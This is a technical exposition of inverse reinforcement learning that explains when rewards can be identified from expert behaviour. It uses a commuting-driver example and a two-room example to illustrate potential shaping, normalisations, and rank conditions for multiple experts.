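# Coverage and identifiability conditions for inferring rewards from demonstrations and exploration data

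## What does it take to infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve, expressed as a reward, from a record of what it did. A reward assigns a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify the reward. People can show a robot how to scramble an egg without being able to state a reward that would make the robot do it well.

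In the largest application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The team needed the reward only to recommend routes, and the reported gain in overall route quality was 16 to 24%. A health economist studying physicians' treatment decisions, an example from Kang's (2026) *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, wants the reward itself because the finding is how physicians trade off risk and benefit. An inferred reward can produce good recommendations and still misrepresent that kind of trade-off.

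### A drive to work as a decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the dynamics), a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A driver commuting to work can be in three states: at home, in a traffic jam, or at work. At home she has two actions. The back lane always takes 16 minutes. The main road takes 10 minutes, but on one morning in five it leads into a jam, where her only action is to wait another 20 minutes. If she cares only about travel time, the rewards are −16 for the lane, −10 for the main road and −20 for the jam. Every step after she arrives has reward 0.

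A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a policy is the total reward it can expect from state s onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The Q-function gives the same total when the agent first takes a particular action a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state).

With γ = 0.9, the main road has Q = −10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−20) = −13.6 and the lane has Q = −16, so the main road's Q is higher by 2.4.

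Each policy also has state-action visitation frequencies, which are the shares of discounted time it spends on each state and action. Kang defines them as (1 − γ) times the sum over t of γ^t times the probability of being in s and taking a at step t. If the driver always takes the main road, taking it from home has a frequency of 0.1, waiting in the jam has 0.018, being at work has the remaining 0.882, and the lane has zero. Demonstrations are a sample from these frequencies and contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards.

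### Two models of the expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the observed agent, the expert, turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. Two behavioural models are standard.

The optimal expert always takes an action with the highest Q. It typically uses a single action in each state, and its choice does not vary smoothly with the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If roadworks cut the travel time on the lane from 16 minutes to 14, our driver would still take the main road every day, but at 13 minutes she would take the lane every day. In each state, an observer learns only that the chosen action was at least as good as the others.

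The entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus in each state is λ times the entropy of its choice there, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for this objective picks actions in proportion to exp(Q/λ):

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ), where the sum runs over all actions a′ in s.

The Q in this formula includes future entropy bonuses, and the value of a state becomes V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ). The driver has only one option in the jam and at work, so she gets no future bonus and her Q-values at home stay at −13.6 and −16. She takes the main road on 73% of mornings with λ = 2.4 and on 56% with λ = 10. As λ shrinks towards zero, she becomes the optimal expert. The difference between the two Q-values equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities. An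 observer who knows λ can therefore recover the margin of 2.4 from her choices, whereas an optimal driver's choices would reveal only which route has the higher Q-value.

This model is easy to confuse with the "Boltzmann-rational" policy, which applies the same exponential rule to the ordinary optimal Q-function, without future entropy bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them. The two models give the same policy for this driver but generally differ when later states offer real choices.

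Economists can explain why choices look random without assuming a taste for randomness. The driver takes the best option every morning, but the observer cannot see some of her reasons, such as a parcel to drop off. Kang proves that if these hidden additions to the reward are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the choices match those of an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 exactly. The proof uses two properties of that distribution. When each option's Q-value receives its own Gumbel draw, the expected value of the best option is log Σ exp(Q), and the probability that a given option is best is its exp(Q) divided by Σ exp(Q). An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations from any record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' explanation because they find it unclear why a person would care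 about the entropy of her own policy.

### Origins

Control theorists studied this question first. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a given control law and sought every performance index for which that law is optimal. He solved the problem completely for the restricted case of a linear system with constant coefficients, one control variable and quadratic losses.

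In the 1970s, economists took up the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. McFadden (1973) inferred preferences from one-off choices between discrete options, Sargent (1978) studied labour demand over time, and Rust (1987) combined the two approaches in what economists call dynamic discrete choice. They mainly wanted to forecast behaviour under untried rules. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so past data contain little variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the high tax and then simulated their behaviour under other rates.

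In machine learning, the problem goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to Cao and colleagues, Russell had already observed that it has no unique solution. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for extracting one of them. One approach picks the reward that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to choose among these rewards, but it adds no evidence about which one the expert has.

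### Four ways to get the reward wrong

**Identifiability** fails when several rewards would fit even unlimited data of the given kind. For example, a driver who always takes the main road instead of the lane may want to save time, want to avoid the lane's potholes, or have no preference. Having no preference corresponds to a constant reward, which fits any expert's behaviour because it makes every action optimal. Watching more of the same trips would not distinguish these explanations, but watching the driver in another town might.

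**Coverage** fails when the data leave out relevant states or actions. A log from mornings when the main road was open doesn't show what the driver does at a "road closed" sign. This overlaps with the first failure, since nobody can identify the reward at a state from data that never include it. The cause is different, though, because the driver's full policy might be enough to identify the reward, and the log contains only part of that policy. A standard measure of coverage, the concentrability coefficient, compares how often a policy of interest visits a state and takes an action there with how often that state and action appear in the data.

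Complete observation is not always necessary. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a coverage coefficient for data from many tasks at once. The coefficient is positive if every error that the method's assumptions allow would change behaviour somewhere in the observed data. In one of the paper's examples, it stays positive even though some combinations of task and state never occur in the data. Those gaps are harmless if the assumptions linking the tasks are true.

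**Sample size** is the most familiar problem. Our entropy-regularised driver with λ = 2.4 takes the main road 73% of the time, but there is about a one in six chance that she takes it exactly nine times in ten mornings. An observer who trusts that count will estimate the margin between the routes at 5.3 minutes when it is 2.4. If she takes the main road all ten times, the estimate is infinite. Cao and colleagues point out that simple counting converges to the true policy when each state appears in the record infinitely often, which never happens in a real log. Error in the estimated policy then causes error in the inferred reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this error for a method that first estimates the expert's policy and then reconstructs a reward by least squares. It fixes in advance which of the indistinguishable rewards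 it is estimating, so that the ambiguity of the reward does not count as estimation error. Its error bound separates the error in the estimated policy from the errors added by approximating the reward numerically.

**Misspecification** is a mismatch between how the expert chooses and how the method assumes the expert chooses. Suppose the driver takes the lane because she hates not knowing when she will arrive. A method that assumes she is indifferent to risk will infer that she enjoys the lane. Skalse and Abate list risk sensitivity among the ways people depart from the standard models, along with hyperbolic discounting, in which the preference for sooner over later is much stronger for short delays than for long ones. Even unlimited data do not correct the error, because the estimate settles on a wrong reward with growing confidence. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write a model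 of human choice free of such errors, so they ask how much error the inference can tolerate.

### What counts as the right answer

Whether any of these failures matters depends on what the reward is for. Under the general test given by Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result in the intended use.

The exact reward is the hardest thing to infer, and behaviour alone cannot determine it. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step, including steps after arrival, raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so it does not change any choice. Finding the constant requires outside knowledge, such as knowing that some action has a reward of zero.

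Recovering the reward up to a constant is a more reasonable goal, and it is enough to predict or plan behaviour under any dynamics on the same states and actions. It is still difficult, because the observer has to separate the expert's immediate reward from the reward it expects later. The observer also has to determine the reward's scale. An optimal expert behaves the same if all its rewards double. An entropy-regularised expert behaves the same if λ doubles too, so the observer needs to know λ.

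Ranking policies correctly in the environment where the expert was observed requires less than identifying the reward, because different rewards can produce the same ranking. But an optimal expert's behaviour shows only what is best, which isn't enough to determine the full ranking. A constant reward, for example, fits that behaviour perfectly but ranks all policies as equal. Imitating the expert in the same environment is easier still. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward.

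These easier targets are not enough for good behaviour in a new environment. For example, an alternative reward, B, could differ from the driver's true reward, A, by penalising the main road from the outset for the risk of a jam and attaching no cost to the jam itself.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | −10 | −13.6 |
| Back lane | −16 | −16 |
| Waiting in the jam | −20 | 0 |
| Q of main road, jam on 20% of mornings | −13.6 | −13.6 |
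| Q of main road, jam on 60% of mornings | −20.8 | −13.6 |
| Best route, jam on 60% of mornings | Back lane | Main road |

While jams occur on one morning in five, A and B give the same Q-values at home, and therefore the same choices under either model of the expert. B is A after potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing behaviour in the original environment. Once roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 60%, a navigation system that had learned B would keep sending the driver down the main road, losing her 4.8 by her own reward. Cao and colleagues stress, with economic forecasting in mind, that a reward that reproduces today's behaviour need not predict behaviour after the environment changes.

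The difficulty of this target depends on the size and kind of the change. If the chance of a jam rises only to 30%, the main road has a Q of −15.4 under A, which still beats the lane, so the advice based on B is right. Rawat and Rust report similar results from econometrics, where some forecasts about changed conditions are the same under every reward that fits the data.

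## How much does one expert in one environment reveal?

Suppose the observer knows exactly the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the expert's policy in every state. A two-room example shows how much about the reward still remains unknown. At each step, an agent in room A or room B can either stay or switch rooms. Each step in B earns 1, each step in A earns 0, and γ = 0.9. The best policy is to switch from A to B and to stay in B. Its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 starting from B and 0.9 × 10 = 9 starting from A.

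### An expert that always acts optimally

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with rewards that depend only on the state, so that the reward is a list R with one number per state. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities when the expert follows its policy, with P*(s) as the row for state s, and let P_a(s) be the corresponding row for some other action a. The value of the expert's policy satisfies V = R + γP*V, which gives V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The immediate reward in a state is the same whichever action the expert takes. Its action is therefore optimal exactly when no other action leads to a higher expected value:

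[P*(s) − P_a(s)] (I − γP*)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

In the two rooms, these inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies this because both sides are equal. Requiring strict inequalities would make the expert's policy the only optimal one and so exclude these solutions, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls "just silly". But this assumes that the expert is never indifferent, which its behaviour cannot confirm.

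When rewards may also depend on the action, the observer can compare actions by their advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), computed for the expert's policy. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the feasible reward set as all rewards under which no action has a positive advantage. Every reward in this set has the form

r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − c(s, a),

where v is any function of the state and E[v(s′)] is its average over the states that can follow s and a. The penalty c(s, a) is zero for actions the expert takes and any number from zero upwards for actions it never takes. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits an explicit description of this kind to Metelli and colleagues (2021) and derives the counterpart for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

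With n states, k actions and an expert that uses one action per state, the formula contains n free values of v and n(k − 1) free penalties, for a total of nk free numbers, as many as the reward has. An optimal expert's behaviour therefore narrows the range of possible rewards but gives no equation that the reward's values must satisfy.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same set geometrically. A policy's return is proportional to the sum of the rewards weighted by its visitation frequencies, so a reward is feasible if the expert's frequencies give at least as high a sum as any other policy's. These rewards form a cone, because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number gives another feasible reward. The paper fixes the scale by considering only rewards that are non-negative and sum to one, which removes the zero reward but keeps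 the constant reward of 1/(nk). *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also defines a feasible set for suboptimal experts, and finds that this set contains many rewards even when the policy is known exactly.

### An entropy-regularised expert

In terms of V, the choice rule for this expert is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

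The observer knows the left-hand side but not V. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues establishes that the policy contains no information about V at all. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the policy π, and v is the expert's value function under that reward.

To prove this, Cao and colleagues substitute the reward into the value formula from the first section, V(s) = λ log Σ exp((r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)])/λ). If V = v, the terms in γ cancel and the right-hand side becomes v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to one, so the logarithm is zero and v solves the equation. It is also the only solution. For any solution V, the smallest value of V − v is at least γ times an average of V − v over possible next states, and hence at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, this smallest value cannot be negative. A similar argument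 shows that the largest value cannot be positive, so V = v.

The rewards that fit the policy therefore differ only by potential shaping. According to Kang, the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar proved the equivalent result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. A reward for n states and k actions has nk numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free numbers, one value of v for each state. One of these is the harmless constant, since adding the same amount to every value of v adds a constant to the reward. The other n − 1 determine how much of the reward the expert gets now and how much it expects later.

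In the two rooms with λ = 1, the expert's values are 12.41 in A and 13.41 in B. In either room, the button that leads to B has a Q-value 0.9 higher than the other button, so the expert presses it 71% of the time. The logarithms of the two choice probabilities are −0.34 for that button and −1.24 for the other. An observer who knew the two values could put them into the formula and recover the true rewards of 0 and 1, but can't work out those values from the choice probabilities alone.

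### The policy's logarithm as a reward

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes λ log π a compatible reward. This reward is higher for actions the expert takes more often, but it doesn't explain why the expert prefers them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that it still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the observed environment.

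This is because shaping terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds v(s₀) − γv(s₁), the second adds γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂), and so on, until only v(s₀) remains. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount from a given starting state. In the two rooms, going to B and staying there has a return of −0.34/0.1 = −3.4 under the reward log π, while never leaving A has a return of −12.4. The difference is 9, the same as under the true reward.

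Unlike an optimal expert, an entropy-regularised expert reveals the complete ranking of policies in its own environment and, once λ is known, the exact differences in value between them. van der Laan and colleagues extend this result to some changes in the available choices, such as when a physician has fewer treatments to choose from. Every compatible reward then predicts the same behaviour and the same change in value. They warn that these guarantees generally fail if the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

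### What happens when someone rewires the buttons

Take the true reward in the two rooms and shape it with v(A) = 0 and v(B) = −10. The new rewards are:

- **Stay in A:** 0 + 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0
- **Switch in A:** 0 + 0 − 0.9 × (−10) = 9
- **Stay in B:** 1 − 10 − 0.9 × (−10) = 0
- **Switch in B:** 1 − 10 − 0.9 × 0 = −9

The best policy is still to switch out of A and stay in B, and the better button in each room is still ahead by 0.9. An entropy-regularised expert also presses the buttons with the same probabilities as before. No record of behaviour in these rooms could distinguish this reward from the true one.

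Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that "switch" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" moves it to the other room. An agent with the shaped reward that starts in A keeps pressing "switch", collecting 9 each time without leaving A. Its return is 90 under the shaped reward but 0 under the true reward. It could have had a true return of 9 by pressing "stay" once and then "switch" forever. An agent that starts in B also presses "stay" to get back to A, because the resulting return of 0.9 × 90 = 81 is far more than it could earn by remaining in B.

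This is consistent with the 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, including the rewired one. Their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In the example, the bonus for pressing "switch" in A would be 9 if the agent arrives in B and 0 if it remains in A, so it would disappear after the rewiring. The observer instead inferred a reward for each room and button, and the 9 is based on the old destination. The observer cannot tell from behaviour in the original rooms whether the 9 is for pressing the button or for reaching B.

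### Which changes to the reward each kind of data leaves undetected

Skalse and colleagues study this question for several kinds of data. They assume an unlimited amount of each kind and ask which changes to the reward would leave the data exactly the same. Skalse and Abate point out that Ng and Russell assumed rewards depend only on the state, while Cao and colleagues assumed they depend on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, which introduces a further ambiguity.

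S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. For example, the driver from the first section might lose 10 every time she takes the main road, or she might lose 50 when she meets a jam and nothing when the road is clear. If there is a jam on one morning in five, the average reward is −10 in both cases, so she would choose the same route.

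Their other type of data is comparisons, in which a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. In the noisy model, the probability that the person prefers one trajectory depends on the difference between the two returns, through the same exponential rule that the entropy-regularised expert follows. In the noiseless model, the person always prefers the trajectory with the higher return.

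| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same v in every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
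| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least those for the noisy version, plus a change of scale |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | A change of scale and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, other changes that keep the order of rewards and leave zero at zero |

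If every trajectory starts in room A, the shaping adds nothing to any of them because v(A) = 0, so a person who compares complete trajectories cannot distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. Comparing trajectories that start in different rooms would reveal the difference. Starting in B and staying there beats starting in A and switching to B by 10 to 9 under the true reward, but loses by 0 to 9 under the shaped one. Comparing fragments is more direct. A single press of "switch" in A and doing nothing there are equally good under the true reward but differ by 9 under the shaped one.

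Noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones. If a person picks the better trajectory 51% of the time in one pair and 99% in another, the frequencies show how much larger the difference in reward is in the second pair. A person who never errs reveals only the order of the trajectories. In the driver's case, the complete trips rank from best to worst as a clear main road (−10), the lane (−16), and the main road with a jam (−10 − 0.9 × 20 = −28). The ranking would be the same if the jam's penalty were 100 instead of 20, but she should then take the lane. Skalse and colleagues find that when outcomes are random, noiseless comparisons can be insufficient to find the best policy, even in the environment where the person made them. They also stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. A person whose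 errors follow another pattern might reveal much less.

If rewards can depend on the next state, an inferred reward may transfer badly to new dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove that if S′-redistribution leaves the data unchanged, the inferred reward can have any average value wherever the dynamics have changed. For example, the driver's behaviour is compatible with a main-road reward of −65 on a clear morning and +210 when she meets a jam. With jams on 20% of mornings, the average is −10, as before, but with jams on 60% of mornings, it rises to +100. Restricting the reward to states and actions removes this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity from potential shaping.

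Combining two kinds of data helps if each can distinguish reward functions that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues observe that most of the kinds they study have similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, so they suggest using data from several environments instead.

### Choosing one reward by normalisation

To report a single reward, an analyst has to fix the n free numbers. A normalisation does this by imposing one equation per state. Most commonly, the analyst picks an anchor action and treats its reward as known in every state, usually zero. Other normalisations require the rewards in each state to sum to zero, or assign a value to a reference policy. Van der Laan and colleagues treat all these as special cases of one condition, which fixes the average reward under a reference policy in each state. They prove that exactly one compatible reward satisfies it.

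Kang gives the calculation for an anchor action with reward zero and λ = 1. The ratios between choice probabilities give the differences between Q-values in each state. For the anchor action a₀, the logarithm of the choice rule gives an equation that contains no unknown reward:

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀|s), where s′ follows s and a₀.

This has a unique solution for V, and with V known, Theorem 1 gives every reward.

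If the anchor in the two rooms is "stay", the equation for A is V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + 1.24, so V(A) = 12.41. The equation for B is V(B) = 0.9 V(B) + 0.34, so V(B) = 3.41. The reward for switching in A is then −0.34 + 12.41 − 0.9 × 3.41 = 9, and for switching in B it is −9. This standard procedure, applied to a perfectly known policy, returns the shaped reward that trapped the agent in A. Other normalisations do no better here:

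| Reward | Stay in A | Switch in A | Stay in B | Switch in B | True return from A after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| "Stay" earns 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| "Switch" earns 0 | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards in each room sum to 0 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| log π, from v = 0 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0 |

All five rewards produce the same policy in the original rooms, so a good fit to the data is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

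Kang describes the anchor action as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can represent. This is correct for the observed environment: for any policy that gives every action positive probability, some reward with a zero anchor fits. But setting the reward for "stay" to zero also means assuming that the expert values a step of staying in A as much as a step of staying in B, which is false in this example. This error matters only when someone uses the reward under new dynamics.

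A restriction on the form of the reward is easier to test than the anchor, which is consistent with every policy. Suppose the analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the room, which is true in this example. That assumption is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. It also implies that the expert heads for B equally often from both rooms. If the expert moved from A to B 71% of the time but stayed in B 80% of the time, the analyst would know that the assumption was wrong.

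Some methods fix v without an explicit normalisation. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues show that this implicitly assumes a constant value function, and so treats the expert as myopic. Kang makes a related point about adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from a learner's. In deterministic environments, if training reaches its ideal end point, the classifier's score equals log π. Turning that score into a reward requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

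A normalisation is only a convention unless the analyst has outside evidence for it. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and Kang notes that its payoff comes from the model's specification, not from the observed choices. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option may reasonably have a reward of zero, or that the analyst could use a separate dataset of recorded rewards for the reference policy. If such a dataset showed that "stay" earns 0 in A and 1 in B, the calculation would return the true reward, and the agent would reach B after the rewiring.

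## Which sets of environments determine the reward?

In the two rooms, the shaped reward (9 for "switch" in A, −9 for "switch" in B) is indistinguishable from the true one at γ = 0.9. A less patient expert, with γ = 0.5, would show the difference, because it heads for B 62% of the time under the true reward and 99% under the shaped one. Swapping the wires would show it even more clearly. An expert with γ = 0.9 would still head for B 71% of the time under the true reward, using the other button in each room, but less than once in 20 million presses under the shaped one.

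Whether shaping the reward leaves an expert's behavior unchanged depends on the discount factor γ and on where actions lead, so a second expert in a different environment can rule out shapings that fit the first expert's behavior.

### One reward written in two ways

Suppose two entropy-regularised experts have the same reward, and the observer knows λ, both policies, both discount factors and both sets of dynamics. Theorem 1 from the previous section applies to each expert separately. The reward therefore has one expression in terms of the first expert's value function v₁ and another in terms of the second expert's v₂, and the two must agree for every state and action:

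λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns.

In the two rooms, take λ = 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The logarithm of the odds that the expert heads for B is 0.9 for the first expert and 0.5 for the second, in both rooms. Write d₁ for v₁(B) − v₁(A) and d₂ for v₂(B) − v₂(A). Two comparisons are enough to find them:

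- **The button that leads to B, compared with the other button in the same room:** the difference in reward is 0.9 − 0.9d₁ according to the first expert and 0.5 − 0.5d₂ according to the second.
- **Staying in B, compared with staying in A:** the difference is 0.9 + 0.1d₁ according to the first and 0.5 + 0.5d₂ according to the second.

Setting the two expressions equal in each line gives d₁ = d₂ = 1. The buttons therefore give no reward of their own, and a step in B gives 1 more reward than a step in A. This matches the true reward up to a constant.

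Cao and colleagues state the general requirement as a property of the two environments. They call a pair *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state s and action a

holds only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. Each side of this equation is a shaping term, the left one invisible in the first environment and the right one invisible in the second. The condition therefore means that no shaping can escape both experts, apart from adding a constant to every reward.

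### The rank condition

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replace this statement about all possible functions, which is awkward to check, with a calculation. For each action a, they place the matrix I − γ₁T¹ₐ next to the matrix I − γ₂T²ₐ, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent columns.

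The matrix has 2n columns. Weighted sums of the first n produce every shaping that is invisible in the first environment, and weighted sums of the last n produce every shaping that is invisible in the second. Each half has n independent columns because I − γT is always invertible, so the rank of the matrix is 2n minus the dimension of the overlap between the two sets of shapings.

That overlap always contains the constants, so its dimension is at least 1 and the rank is at most 2n − 1. Constants change no expert's policy, so observing more experts cannot rule them out. If the rank is lower, the overlap also contains a non-constant shaping that the observer cannot rule out.

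For the two rooms with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix is:

| | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch in A | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Switch in B | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Ten times the sum of the first two columns equals twice the sum of the last two. This relation corresponds to the unavoidable constant, since an extra reward of 1 per step is worth 10 to the first expert and 2 to the second. No other combination cancels, so the rank is 3, as required. If both experts had γ = 0.9 and the same wiring, the right half of the matrix would repeat the left half, so the rank would be 2 and watching the second expert would add nothing. If both have γ = 0.9 but the second expert's buttons are swapped, the rank is again 3.

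Rolland and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to that of Cao and colleagues and extend it to more experts. Each further expert adds n unknown values and nk equations, so the system for m experts must have rank mn − 1. Three experts can determine a reward that no two of them determine, because a shaping remains possible only if it is consistent with all three.

Environments without special structure pass the test. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition probabilities and rewards for problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, the required value, in all 100 trials, as expected for 90 equations in 36 unknowns with random coefficients. A more structured example was a grid of 100 cells in which the agent tries to move up, down, left or right but sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell instead. The true reward depended on both the cell and the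 action, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. Two experts with the same discount factor, one facing random moves 40% of the time and the other 20%, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

A pair of environments can pass the test and still give an inaccurate reward when the observer's estimate of the experts' behavior is slightly off. Suppose the second expert in the two rooms has γ = 0.89 instead of 0.5. The rank is still 3, but the two experts now behave almost identically. If the observer overestimates how often the second expert heads for B by one percentage point, the inferred difference in value between the rooms changes from 1 to about −4, and "switch" in A appears to earn a bonus of more than 4. With γ = 0.5, the same mistake changes the difference only from 1 to about 0.9. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio between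 the matrix's largest and second-smallest singular values, which measures how much the equations can magnify errors. They use the second-smallest because the smallest is always zero, due to the constant.

These results all require an expert whose choice probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another. Rolland and colleagues show that the bonus for randomness can use strongly convex regularisers other than entropy. An optimal expert, however, provides only inequalities on the reward in each environment. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal experts in suitably chosen environments can still identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a scale.

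### Changing only the discount factor

When two experts face the same dynamics T and differ only in patience, the condition becomes simpler. A shaping that escapes both experts must satisfy

v₁ − v₂ = Tₐ(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected next value of the function γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ must be the same whichever action the expert takes. If only constant functions have this property, then γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ is constant, and substituting that back into the equation makes v₁ and v₂ constant too. Two discount factors are therefore enough exactly when the expert's choices can affect the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state. To test this, one subtracts the transition table of each action from that of a reference action, stacks the differences and checks whether the resulting matrix has rank n − 1. In the two rooms, the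 buttons lead to different places, so the rank is 1, as required. The 100-cell grid also passed the test.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and two experts, whose discount factors were 0.95 and 0.25. They fitted a reward numerically from six random starting points. With one expert's policy, the fitted rewards reproduced that policy almost perfectly but missed the true reward. With both policies, all six runs came close to the true reward up to a constant. They attribute the remaining errors, about a tenth as large as with one policy, to the numerical optimiser.

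The observer has to know both discount factors, but a person's γ is rarely known. An experimenter can still change it by a known proportion. If the task has a 10% chance of ending after each step, and the person's actions don't affect any reward after it ends, the effect is the same as multiplying γ by 0.9.

### Doing without a second expert

If the reward depends only on the state, one expert can be enough, and the condition is the same as the one for two discount factors. An observer can therefore either find a second expert with different patience or assume that actions carry no reward of their own. Under that assumption, any preference between two actions in the same state must come from where they lead:

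λ log [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ(Eₐ[v(s′)] − E_b[v(s′)]).

Every choice compares the values of some future states. If these comparisons connect all the states, the observer knows v up to a constant, and Theorem 1 gives the reward.

For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues express this as a property of a graph. Two states are linked if the expert can move to either of them from some state, and the reward is identifiable if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. For example, a nurse who always alternates between day and night shifts and chooses only the ward never chooses between a day shift and a night shift, so adding c to the reward of every day shift and subtracting c/γ from that of every night shift would leave her behaviour unchanged.

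A link counts only if the expert can choose it. A driver who takes the main road may end up at work or in a jam, but since the outcome is random, her choice of road does not show which outcome she prefers. Cao and colleagues point out that the paper that introduced adversarial IRL gave a similar condition without stating precisely what the actions must be able to do, and that on some readings this condition is too weak. For random environments, their own graph test also requires the number of linearly independent actions in each state to equal the number of possible next states.

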